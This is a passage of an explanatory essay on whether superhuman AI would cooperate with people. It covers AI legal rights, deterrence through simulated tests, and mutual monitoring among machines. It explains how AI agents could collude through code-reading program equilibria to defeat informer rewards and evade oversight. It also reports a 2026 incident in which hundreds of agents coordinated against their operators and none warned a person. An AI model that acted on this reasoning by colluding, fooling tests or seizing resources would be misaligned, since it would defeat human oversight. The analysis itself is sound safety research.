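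They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Unlike the buyer and seller, the two sides can't repeat the game, because the loser may not exist afterwards.

Several obvious remedies fail. Threatening to punish the machine adds little when it already expects to be shut down. A contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. People could promise the machine a right not to be switched off while still making it work for them, but they would lose by keeping the promise, so the machine would have reason to doubt it. The promise also works only for certain payoffs. In the original game, people can give 1,500 of their 5,000 to a machine that obeys and keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving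 it alone. If a one-sided attack brings them only 3,999, no division satisfies both sides, because the machine still needs at least 1,000 to make obeying as good as fighting, which leaves people with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give such machines the private-law rights that companies have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, but not the right to vote. A machine could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goal, and a court could enforce the bargain because the stakes are small. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring, so both do better by keeping the peace.

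Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. That isn't quite right, because with a discount factor of δ per round, trade can never be worth more than 3/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. But rounds can be shorter than a year. If the discount factor is 0.9 per year, about 167 bargains a year would be enough, and they expect many billions of agreements in all. So the proposal still works with discounting, as long as trade is frequent and valuable enough.

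A more serious problem is that the winner's payoff is fixed. Traders in the model grow richer without limit, while a machine that seizes everything gets 5,000 and then the game ends. In reality, the machine could keep gaining from the resources it seized, as in the earlier example, where a successful seizure brought 10 and then *a* every year. If the 5,000 is meant to include all those later gains, we can't tell whether 1,667 bargains are enough without knowing how much the machine could do alone, which is the question in dispute.

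Even when both sides would do best by keeping the peace, fear can lead them to attack. If one party attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each, each should trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 5,100, the limit is about 9%. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help here by giving both sides a shared expectation of what the other will do. It may, but each side would also see the other's power changing. A party that is stronger now but will be weaker later has a reason to attack while it can, which political scientists call the Thucydides trap. Salib and Goldstein think that gains from trade remove this reason, but that is true only if people expect the machine to keep trading after it becomes the stronger party.

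The evidence they cite comes from dealings among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war also find that countries that depend on each other economically fight less, though major trading partners did go to war in 1914. In all these cases, neither side could easily have done without the other permanently.

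One of their footnotes describes a less encouraging case, in which a group's value to society didn't protect its property from those strong enough to take it. They quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Foreign traders stopped giving Portuguese merchants credit because they couldn't collect a debt from a man in the Inquisition's prison. Portugal as a whole would have gained by leaving the merchants alone, but the Inquisition profited from robbing them, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

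The best argument for the proposal is that a machine with savings has something to lose. Courts could fine it for fraud or violence, as they fine companies, whereas a machine that owns nothing and expects deletion has no reason to fear them. Critics worry that wealth would also make the machine more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that the new incentives would on balance make conflict less likely. That is plausible for a machine that depends on trade with people for its income, but less so for one that is buying chip factories in order to stop needing people, because each profitable trade helps it reach the point where it can stop trading.

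AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, also discusses whether companies could make money from AIs with such rights. A company that pays billions to train a model will want to keep what the model earns, and a country that lets models keep some of their earnings may lose business to one that doesn't. Lawmakers might therefore have to act against the wishes of the whole industry.

Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to machines within a wide range around human-level power. They accept that a machine that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Their proposal could make the early stages of an intelligence explosion safer, but for how long depends on how quickly machines become too powerful for law to affect.

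### Good's rule for inferiors

If people can't punish the machine, perhaps something else could. Late in his essay, Vinge mentions a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembers from I. J. Good in the 1960s but can no longer find in print. He paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He calls the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and says most of his friends don't believe in it because its payoff is so hard to express in game theory.

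Cooperating with people could be a kind of insurance for a superintelligence. However powerful a machine becomes, it can't be sure that nothing more powerful exists on a distant planet or will be built later. Suppose that leaving people enough to live well would take a millionth of its resources, and that a stronger power might turn up and take everything it owned if it had treated people badly. Treating them well is then worthwhile if the machine thinks the chance of this is above one in a million. People need very little by the standards of a superintelligence, so even a remote possibility could be enough.

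The rule also requires the right sort of treatment. A machine that wants to fill the universe with park benches would want a stronger power to let it build them, so under the rule it should let people do what they want.

The stronger power might, however, have other principles. It might dislike machines that waste resources on weaker creatures, or it might judge that a machine which spared its rivals was too foolish to be a useful ally. If the machine thinks a power that punishes kindness is as likely as one that punishes cruelty, the two possibilities cancel out and sparing people provides no insurance. There is some reason to think the power that punishes cruelty is more likely, since it may be insuring itself against something stronger still, while it is hard to see what anyone would gain by punishing kindness as such. But this is a weak reason to spare people, and it would be weaker still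 for a machine that had reached the edge of the reachable universe without meeting anyone.

The machine would also have to decide which inferiors Good's rule covers. People rarely apply it to chickens, let alone bacteria. A machine might exclude everything below itself, including people, or it might conclude that people have little ground to object to bad treatment because they treat their own inferiors badly.

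The judge could also be human. The machine's makers might run it in a simulated world and watch what it does when it thinks it has won. A machine that can't tell whether it is in such a test has a reason to behave well even when it seems to have all the power. This still relies on punishment, but people don't need to be strong inside the world the machine sees. They do need to build a world that fools the machine, which gets harder as the machine becomes more intelligent. OpenAI's recent models already show signs of suspecting tests more often than earlier ones did. Once the machine is sure it has reached the real world, it no longer has this reason to behave well.

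### Whether a machine without benevolence would last

Cannon instead asks whether a superintelligence without benevolence could survive for long. He agrees with Joshua Fox that nobody should rely on benevolence appearing by itself and that engineers should build it in. But he suspects that a ruthless superintelligence might defeat itself, and gives two reasons.

His first argument is that the machine could destroy what its own goal depends on. He asks whether a machine could succeed at making money, winning wars or curing cancer if it wiped out the conditions that make those things possible. A machine can't make money if nobody is left to trade with. This argument works for goals that depend on people continuing to exist, but a machine can search for prime numbers without them. Whether the machine would fail at curing cancer depends on how its makers defined success. If its goal is that nobody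 should have cancer, it could achieve that by killing everyone.

Cannon also doubts that a superintelligence could last if it were too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that, in his view, have made humans more benevolent. Those pressures are real, but they rewarded kindness towards those who could help or retaliate. People who cheated their neighbours found it harder to get help, and groups whose members fought one another lost to more cooperative groups. Yet slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies whose free members cooperated with one another, and farm animals still benefit very little from human cooperation.

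Cannon offers his argument as a doubt, not a proof. Even if he is right that ruthlessness would harm a machine in the long run, his argument gives people some hope only if that harm comes before the machine harms them. A machine that ruined itself after 500 years could have killed everyone in the first year.

Evolutionary pressure towards benevolence also requires competitors. A single machine that controls everything has no rival to lose to and no one whose help it might need, so it would not face this pressure. Several machines of similar power would face some of it, because each would have to deal with others that could hurt it.

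## Whether many machines would keep one another in check

Even if a machine were too powerful for people to punish, other machines might deter it. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks this could be people's best protection. He argued in 1998 that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on mutual accountability, which works only when people can see what others are doing. He has since applied the idea to AI.

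### Setting machines to watch machines

Brin set out his plan in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023). He expects machines to become so fast that only other machines can catch them lying or cheating. He therefore wants them to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware. A machine that exposed another's misconduct would earn rewards such as memory or processing power. People and machines would refuse to do business with any machine that wouldn't identify itself.

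Having machines watch one another is attractive because the watchers would improve along with the machines they watch, while human inspectors would fall behind. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, agreed with a reader that this kind of competition needs rules and referees. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026), he still calls such competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. The idea is older than his essays. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* credits it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book of the same name came out in 1988.

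AI researchers have proposed narrower ways for machines to check one another. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If one claims that a bridge design is safe and the other points to a weld that will fail, an engineer can check the weld without understanding the whole design. This is a good answer to the worry that human judges couldn't follow a debate between much cleverer systems, but it works only if the systems are really trying to beat each other.

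### What the balance requires

Machines will protect people by keeping one another in check only if they are similar in strength, their interests conflict, and at least one of them has a reason to take people's side.

Machines can be similar in strength only if no single project wins the race outright. The easiest way to get many machines of similar strength is to copy one, but copies will probably want the same things, so a hundred of them may provide no more of a check than one. If a plot needs 100 machines and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none reports it is about 0.6% when they decide independently, but 95% when they are copies that all decide alike.

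Rivalry between strong parties doesn't necessarily help a weak one. In the eighteenth century, none of Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted another to gain too much power. They kept the balance by dividing Poland among themselves, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. Belgium did better because Britain didn't want a rival to hold the coast opposite its own. Britain helped to guarantee Belgian neutrality in 1839 and went to war over it in 1914. A machine might similarly defend people to keep their land and power stations from a rival, but it could get the same security by agreeing with the rival to take half each.

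### How machines could come to trust one another

That sort of agreement is a danger in any scheme that relies on competition. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that agents who get better at cooperating can harm those they leave out, as companies do when they fix prices. It cites research suggesting that pricing software may make collusion more likely even if the programs never communicate explicitly.

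Machines may also have a way of making agreements that people lack. In the buyer and seller's prisoner's dilemma, where two honest parties get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each and a lone cheat gets 5, both cheat if they meet only once. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player submits a program that makes the choice, and each program can read the other's code first. One such program is:

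*Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise cheat.*

If both players submit this program, they cooperate and each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then cheats. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even if the two play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same program had already appeared in papers from 1984 and 1988 and a book from 1998.

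The rule is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single space will cheat each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes two more robust designs. One program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. This looks circular when it meets its own copy, since each seems to be waiting for the other, but logic provides a way out:

1. Let C be the statement that both copies cooperate.
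2. If C has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, so C will be true. Anyone can prove this much by reading the code.
3. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if a formal system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C.
4. So C has a proof, and both copies cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

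The other design uses simulation. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average, and always in cooperation. Against this design, a program that always cheats gets 5 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. Simulation doesn't require understanding the other program's code, so it would suit neural networks better than proofs would.

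### Why rewards for informers might fail

Brin's rewards are meant to create a prisoner's dilemma among machines that misbehave. Two machines might each know that the other has broken the rules. If the payoffs are the same as before, with silence in place of honesty and reporting in place of cheating, each machine does better by reporting the other, so people find out about both.

If the machines can read each other's code, both can run a program that keeps quiet only when the other program is identical. Silence is then stable. Raising the reward for a lone informer from 5 to 5,000 changes nothing, because if one machine switches to informing, the programs no longer match and the other informs too. People would have to give each machine more when both inform than the 3 it gets when both keep quiet. If the machines are planning to take everything people own, people have little to offer that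 would be worth more.

Large rewards become useful again when machines can't read each other reliably. If an informer has a chance q of passing for a loyal partner, its expected payoff is 5q + (1 − q), which is more than the 3 it would get by staying loyal only if q is above 50%. With a reward of 41 instead of 5, any chance above 5% is enough.

Duclaux and colleagues used cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion and varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. The more the programs could learn, the more cooperation they could sustain, and the more cooperation emerged in simulated populations where successful programs spread. They conclude that designers should pay attention to how much AI agents can know about one another.

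This complicates Brin's proposal that machines examine one another's operations closely to catch misconduct, because the same openness would help conspiring machines confirm that their partners are loyal. People could let machines see one another's actions but not their code, though machines that can run copies of one another might not need to see the code.

### Whether people could join in, or look in

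People can't make these agreements on equal terms, because they can't hand over a readable copy of their intentions, and even if they could, they might change their minds the next day. A machine that would prefer a deal with people might still choose one with another machine, because it could check that the other machine would keep its side.

Institutions may give people a partial substitute for programs that others can read. Duclaux and colleagues say company bylaws and constitutions can serve this purpose, because others can read them and they bind whoever adopts them. People could therefore offer machines a published law instead of a personal promise. But legislatures can amend laws, and a machine would have to predict how judges will interpret them, so a law is a much weaker guarantee than a proof about code.

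On the other hand, if one machine can show another what it will do, it could show people too. Overseers could use a simple program to check the machine's proof, or run their own simulations. More broadly, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit everyone, partly because improvements in the ability to threaten others tend to cancel out. That argument wouldn't apply if machines could verify one another's promises but people couldn't, because the improvements wouldn't be widely shared.

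At present the easiest kind of inspection is checking whether two machines are identical, which helps copies more than it helps overseers. Two machines can confirm that they are identical without understanding their own code, and each then has a good idea of what the other will do. An overseer who learns this still doesn't know whether either machine is dangerous. To find that out she needs proofs or an understanding of how the model works, and nobody can yet prove much about a model made of billions of numbers.

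### What the July 2026 incident shows

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that AI agents can coordinate against their operators' wishes. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part.

These agents were not rivals. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that a single internal model was the main one involved, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. METR also found that many of the agents had a common objective. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether machines with conflicting goals would unite, and it didn't test Brin's plan, because nobody offered the agents a reward for reporting one another.

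The incident is still a bad sign for plans that rely on copies to inform on each other. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she was surprised by how willingly the agents helped their peers, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, reports that METR found no evidence that any of the agents tried to warn a person. One would expect at least a few warnings from over a thousand independent witnesses.

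The agents were far from superintelligent, and investigators could read much of what the agents had written to one another. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A superintelligence might be better at hiding a plot, or might have no wish to join one. But isolation failed against much weaker machines, so people shouldn't count on it to stop superintelligent ones from colluding.

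### Which machines would spread

Even without a plot, the mix of machines would change over time, because some would expand or get copied more than others. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that this would favour cooperative machines, as he thinks evolution has often favoured cooperative living things. In his example, a forager who has a lucky day shares her food with one who found nothing. Later their luck reverses, he feeds her, and both survive. A forager who never shares starves during her first long run of bad luck.

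A full forager in this story loses little by sharing, because she would gain little from more food. Vallstrom notes that human well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. He expects wealth to make machines more cooperative for the same reason. This needn't be true of a machine whose goal is to have as many park benches as possible, since the billionth bench counts as much toward that goal as the first. The generous forager also survives only because the man she fed can feed her later, and people may have nothing comparable to offer a superintelligence.

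The opposing argument is that machines that spend nothing on people can put everything into growth, and so will outnumber the rest. How serious this is depends on how much the other machines spend. If a machine spends 1% of its income on people, and so grows 1% more slowly than one that spends nothing, it will have doubled in size 99 times when the other has doubled 100 times, and will be half as big. It would take enormous growth to open even that gap, since 100 doublings would turn a kilogram of machinery into more than half the mass of the Sun. If the machine spent 20%, it would end up about a millionth the size of the other.

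A small budget for people could therefore survive a long period of growth, and a superintelligence with the resources of a solar system could keep people comfortable on far less than 1% of them. The danger is greater at the beginning, when all the machines are on Earth and people use a large share of the available land and energy. Vallstrom points out that exponential expansion can't continue forever because everything takes up space. Once the space is full, the danger returns, because machines can then grow only at one another's expense, and even a slight disadvantage can eventually eliminate those that provide for people.

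Generous machines might last longer if they cooperated only with other generous machines. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cheats could invade a population of programs that always cooperated, but not one whose members cooperated only with proof that the other program would too. Machines could likewise refuse to work with any machine that spent less than 1% on people. If each machine gets 3 from working together and 1 from refusing, it would lose 0.03 by spending 1% on people and 2 by losing its partners, so even a machine that didn't care about people would spend the 1%.

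The same reasoning applies to a rule against helping people. If most machines refused to work with any that spent resources on humans, a generous machine would lose its partners and soon fall behind. Either rule can sustain itself once enough machines follow it, so the outcome depends heavily on which becomes common first. For now, people decide which models to copy, so they have some influence over which rule spreads.

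## Experiments on whether more intelligent agents cooperate more

The rule that spreads will depend partly on how capable agents behave when they could gain by cheating. Game theory describes what perfectly rational players would do, but real players make mistakes and sometimes care about each other. Researchers have therefore studied how real players, at first people and more recently language models, behave in games simple enough to count who cooperates.

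### People with higher test scores

*Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), by the economist Garett Jones, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that others had run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Jones had no test scores for individual players, so he used each university's average score on the SAT, a common entrance exam. He reported that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points higher their university's average was. The result held up in several statistical checks, but universities with higher scores differ in many other ways, such as how wealthy their students are, so intelligence may not be the cause.

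In *Cognitive Skills Affect Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment* (2009), Stephen Burks and colleagues had about 1,000 trainee truck drivers each take the same cognitive tests and play a single-round prisoner's dilemma for real money. One player moved first, and the other could base their response on that move. Trainees with higher scores predicted other people's choices more accurately. When they moved second, they also distinguished more sharply between partners who had cooperated and partners who hadn't. They were more patient too, a trait that favours cooperation in repeated games.

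So the more able truckers were more discriminating, which isn't the same as being kinder. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine found the opposite of Jones's result when nobody could reward or punish a choice later.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos ran the cleanest test of repeated play in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave students a reasoning test made up of abstract visual puzzles, then split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise very similar. Students played only within their own group. Both groups had the same payoffs and the same 75% chance, after each round, of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

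The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at the start. With practice, the higher-scoring groups cooperated nearly all the time, while cooperation declined in the lower-scoring groups. The researchers traced the gap to a small but persistent tendency of lower-scoring players to cooperate less often after a partner had just cooperated, even though cooperating would have earned them more over the whole game.

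Small lapses like these add up quickly, and a single one can start a run of retaliation. If each player lapses in 1% of rounds, a pair has about a 92% chance of getting through four rounds without a lapse. At 5%, the chance falls to about 66%.

When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, the difference between the groups disappeared. This suggests that the higher scorers had cooperated more because they were more consistent at following a profitable strategy, not because they cared more about other people. If they had cared more, they would have cooperated more in the shorter games too.

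### One round of a public goods game

Many experiments on language models use a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players. In the version used in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them all into a common pool. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing.

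Suppose three players contribute and one doesn't. The pool of 300 points doubles to 600, so each player receives 150. The contributors finish with 150 each, and the fourth player finishes with 250 because they kept their own 100. The table shows one player's result in every case.

| Other players who contribute | Result if the player contributes | Result if the player keeps the points |
|---|---|---|
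| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A player always gets 50 more by keeping the points than by contributing them. But if all four players keep their points, they get 100 each, half of what they would have got if they had all contributed.

### Reasoning models that kept their points

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Li and Shirado compared four reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies, and had each model play a single round 100 times.

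| Company | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

The models in most of these pairs differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone, telling it to write out a set number of steps before choosing. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% of the time when it wrote 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by more than half.

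By the standards of game theory, o1 played correctly for a single round, since it had no reason to expect another. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments on students, where the more intelligent groups cooperated more only when they were likely to meet the same partner again.

The results of Li and Shirado's ten-round games are more worrying. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models in advance that the game would continue, but after each round the models learned what the others had done and played again with the same group. Groups of four o1 models still contributed only about 20% of the time. They earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models. The most a group can gain over keeping its points is 4,000. In groups with two of each, the o1 models earned more than the GPT-4o models by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o then contributed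 less and less, and total contributions fell below half.

As a possible explanation, Li and Shirado suggest that models' quick answers are generous because developers train them to be helpful to people. The methods behind reasoning models, they add, come partly from programs that play poker, where one player's gain is always another's loss.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, only one of which let its members reward or punish each other. The experimenters multiplied contributions to a shared pool by 1.6, so when all seven copies shared a pool, each token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the copy that contributed it. A punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

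The four ordinary models' average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, and none of their copies gave 5 or fewer. People in a similar experiment averaged 18.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and gave 5 or fewer 69% of the time, often with the explanation that this maximised its own payoff.

However, the results for another reasoning model, o3-mini, don't fit the paper's title so well. As the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, but its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 36.9. That is less than the 40 each copy would have had if none had contributed or punished anyone. At high effort it used punishment more, relative to rewards, than any other model tested, which may explain the lower earnings. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at that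 setting, so the figures may be partly due to chance.

### What newer models do

These reasoning models were among the first, and later ones don't show a simple decline in cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against a scripted partner that was either generous or exploitative. The older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) cooperated in 43% to 57% of rounds, and three newer reasoning models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3) in 52% to 57%.

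The newer models' averages combine a 91% cooperation rate with generous partners and an 18% rate with exploitative ones. The newer models also made fewer plain mistakes than the older ones. In a separate game where cooperating was always the best choice for both players, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they were copying a partner who had cheated.

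This resembles the results for people. The more capable players were better at telling when cooperation would benefit them, but they weren't more generous in every situation. In the last round, when cheating no longer had consequences, GPT-5.2 always cheated a generous partner and Claude 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, but not always with other partners. The newer models understood the game equally well, so skill alone doesn't explain why they differed in how they treated a helpful partner once they had nothing more to gain.

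*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models were about as good as one another at coordinating and competing, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round games. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

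Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% in Google's small Flash models. If greater capability made models either more or less cooperative, both companies' models should have changed in the same direction.

Affonso also sees signs that larger models cooperate more, because Anthropic's cheapest models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%. That comparison is less reliable because the cheaper models played against both fixed strategies and other models, including some that nearly always cheated, while the larger ones played only against fixed strategies, and just once in each setting. Opus 4.6's average depends heavily on its opponents, since it cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had cheated.

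*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that every model it tested except GPT-4o cheated almost every time in an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma. Telling some models how similar they were to their partner could reduce the cheating, presumably because a similar partner is likely to make the same choice. This is a weaker form of the reasoning that lets identical programs cooperate. Giving models this information worked much less well in a public goods game with more than two players.

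### Prompts, textbooks and imaginary points

These results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous contributor in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. But in Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and slightly more often after its partner had cheated. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, no matter how much of the earlier play its prompt contained. In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% to 25% as the history in its prompt grew longer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that additional information in the prompt can influence models' play relatively easily.

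A person whose choices changed this much with the wording of the instructions would not seem to have a stable tendency to cooperate. The models may not have one either, or each prompt may lead them to treat the game as a different kind of situation.

These games also appear in models' training data. Many textbooks describe the prisoner's dilemma and advise copying whatever one's partner did last, a strategy called tit for tat. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the newer models' explanations of their choices mentioned tit for tat by name. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, but a model can still recognise the payoffs. If it is repeating a known solution, its choices don't tell us much about what it would do in a dispute that no textbook covers.

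The most serious doubt is that a model can do nothing with the points it wins, whereas the truckers and students played for money they could spend. A model's moves in these games, like its answers to questions about its values, may not match what it does when a long task gives it something to gain. An agent that has learned to put finishing its work above everything else might share points readily in a game and still take computing time that another agent needs.

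### Whether capability could produce cooperation by itself

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper presented at a machine learning conference, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that making machines more capable will not make them cooperative. They define cooperation differently from most game theorists, as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. For example, if everyone drives on the left, no driver benefits from switching to the right.

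Repeated games usually have many equilibria. In a public goods game with no known last round, patient players can sustain full contributions, but they can also get stuck in a pattern where nobody contributes. A player who is very good at responding to the others will do well in either pattern, but that skill doesn't determine which one the group ends up in.

Under this definition, cooperation is a property of the whole society and can include competition that leads to good results. Two pricing programs that learn to keep prices high are cooperating in the ordinary sense, but Trivedi and colleagues count this as a failure because it moves customers into a worse equilibrium.

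They call today's methods solipsistic because developers train and test AI systems against a world that doesn't react. The training text and the exams stay the same however clever the model becomes. But once companies release a system, people and other machines adapt to it. In their opening example, rival AI booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are supposedly full.

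Their main argument for why more capability would not help is that exploiting a pattern can destroy it. Suppose a booking agent could win its users 10 more tables a night if restaurants went on as before, but the restaurants' response costs it 15. The change looks like an improvement of 10 on last month's data and is a loss of 5 in practice. In general:

change in real performance = direct gain + Σ (effect of each other party's adjustment × size of that adjustment)

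If the other parties' adjustments hurt it enough, their combined harm outweighs the system's direct gain. The more aggressively the system exploits a pattern, the more reason the others have to adjust.

The algebra is right, but it depends on others being able to respond in ways that hurt the system. Trivedi and colleagues note that people and institutions adapt much more slowly than machines. If a superintelligence acted too quickly for anyone to respond, or had grown too strong for the response to matter, exploitation would no longer be self-defeating. The conclusion that such a machine is unlikely to cooperate might still be true, but for the simpler reason that it would have little to lose by exploiting others.

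### Objections and replies

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system could not predict everyone's adaptations and plan for them, because nobody has data on a situation that has never occurred, there are too many possible combinations of reactions to calculate, and people react to the predictions themselves. They cite financial markets, where traders quickly remove any exploitable pattern.

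The point about predictions is weaker than it looks, because people's reactions to a forecast don't make accurate prediction impossible in principle. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster who knows how voters react to forecasts can still publish an accurate one. Suppose a candidate will get 66% of the vote minus a tenth of whatever share the pollster announces. If the pollster announces 66%, the candidate will get 59.4%, but if the pollster announces 60%, he will get 60%. A real pollster would find it hard to know how voters react. Markets are also hard to beat partly because many able traders compete, and a superintelligence might not face competitors as able as itself.

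Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor shouldn't arrange society by itself, because people need to be able to challenge decisions and will resist arrangements they consider illegitimate. This is a good reason to object to such a machine, but it would restrain the machine only if people's resistance could stop it.

Others object that developers can train models to cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues answer that training rewards good behaviour in front of a fixed judge, so a model may learn to satisfy the judge without behaving well elsewhere. That is a real risk, but Affonso's results partly support the objection. Cooperation differs so much between companies' models that training probably affects it strongly, whether or not the companies intended it to.

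Critics argue that competition will weed out uncooperative machines only when the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. Companies can retrain a machine or operate it under another name, so its reputation may not follow it.

They recommend testing systems against partners that adapt, designing institutions along with the machines, and protecting people's ability to make their own decisions. Adaptive partners would improve the experiments described here. De Melo and colleagues used only scripted partners, and Affonso did the same when testing the most advanced models. Those partners could not learn to exploit the model or to trust it.

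### Building cooperative skill directly

Dafoe and colleagues had proposed a research programme in 2020 to build the skills that cooperation needs. Joel Leibo, of Google DeepMind, is an author of both papers. The programme covers four abilities, which the earlier paper illustrates with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding:** a car should be able to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
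- **Communication:** it should recognise a police officer's wave, and be able to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.
- **Commitment:** another driver may let it into a lane only if it can credibly promise to move on and not stay there.
- **Institutions:** a navigation app could coordinate routes so that everyone arrives sooner, provided that each driver does better by following it.

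Both papers argue that developers have focused too much on systems that work alone, but they differ on how to measure progress. Dafoe and colleagues want training environments in which cooperative skills are necessary, learnable and measurable. Trivedi and colleagues think a high score in such an environment could be misleading if the other players don't adapt as real ones would.

The 2020 programme would mainly improve a machine's ability to cooperate. The students' results suggest that this ability matters, since the lower-scoring groups lost money through inconsistency even when cooperation would have been profitable. But a skilled machine may prefer not to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that some cooperative skills are close to coercive ones. For example, a machine that can make others believe its promises can probably make them believe its threats too.

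### How far the results extend

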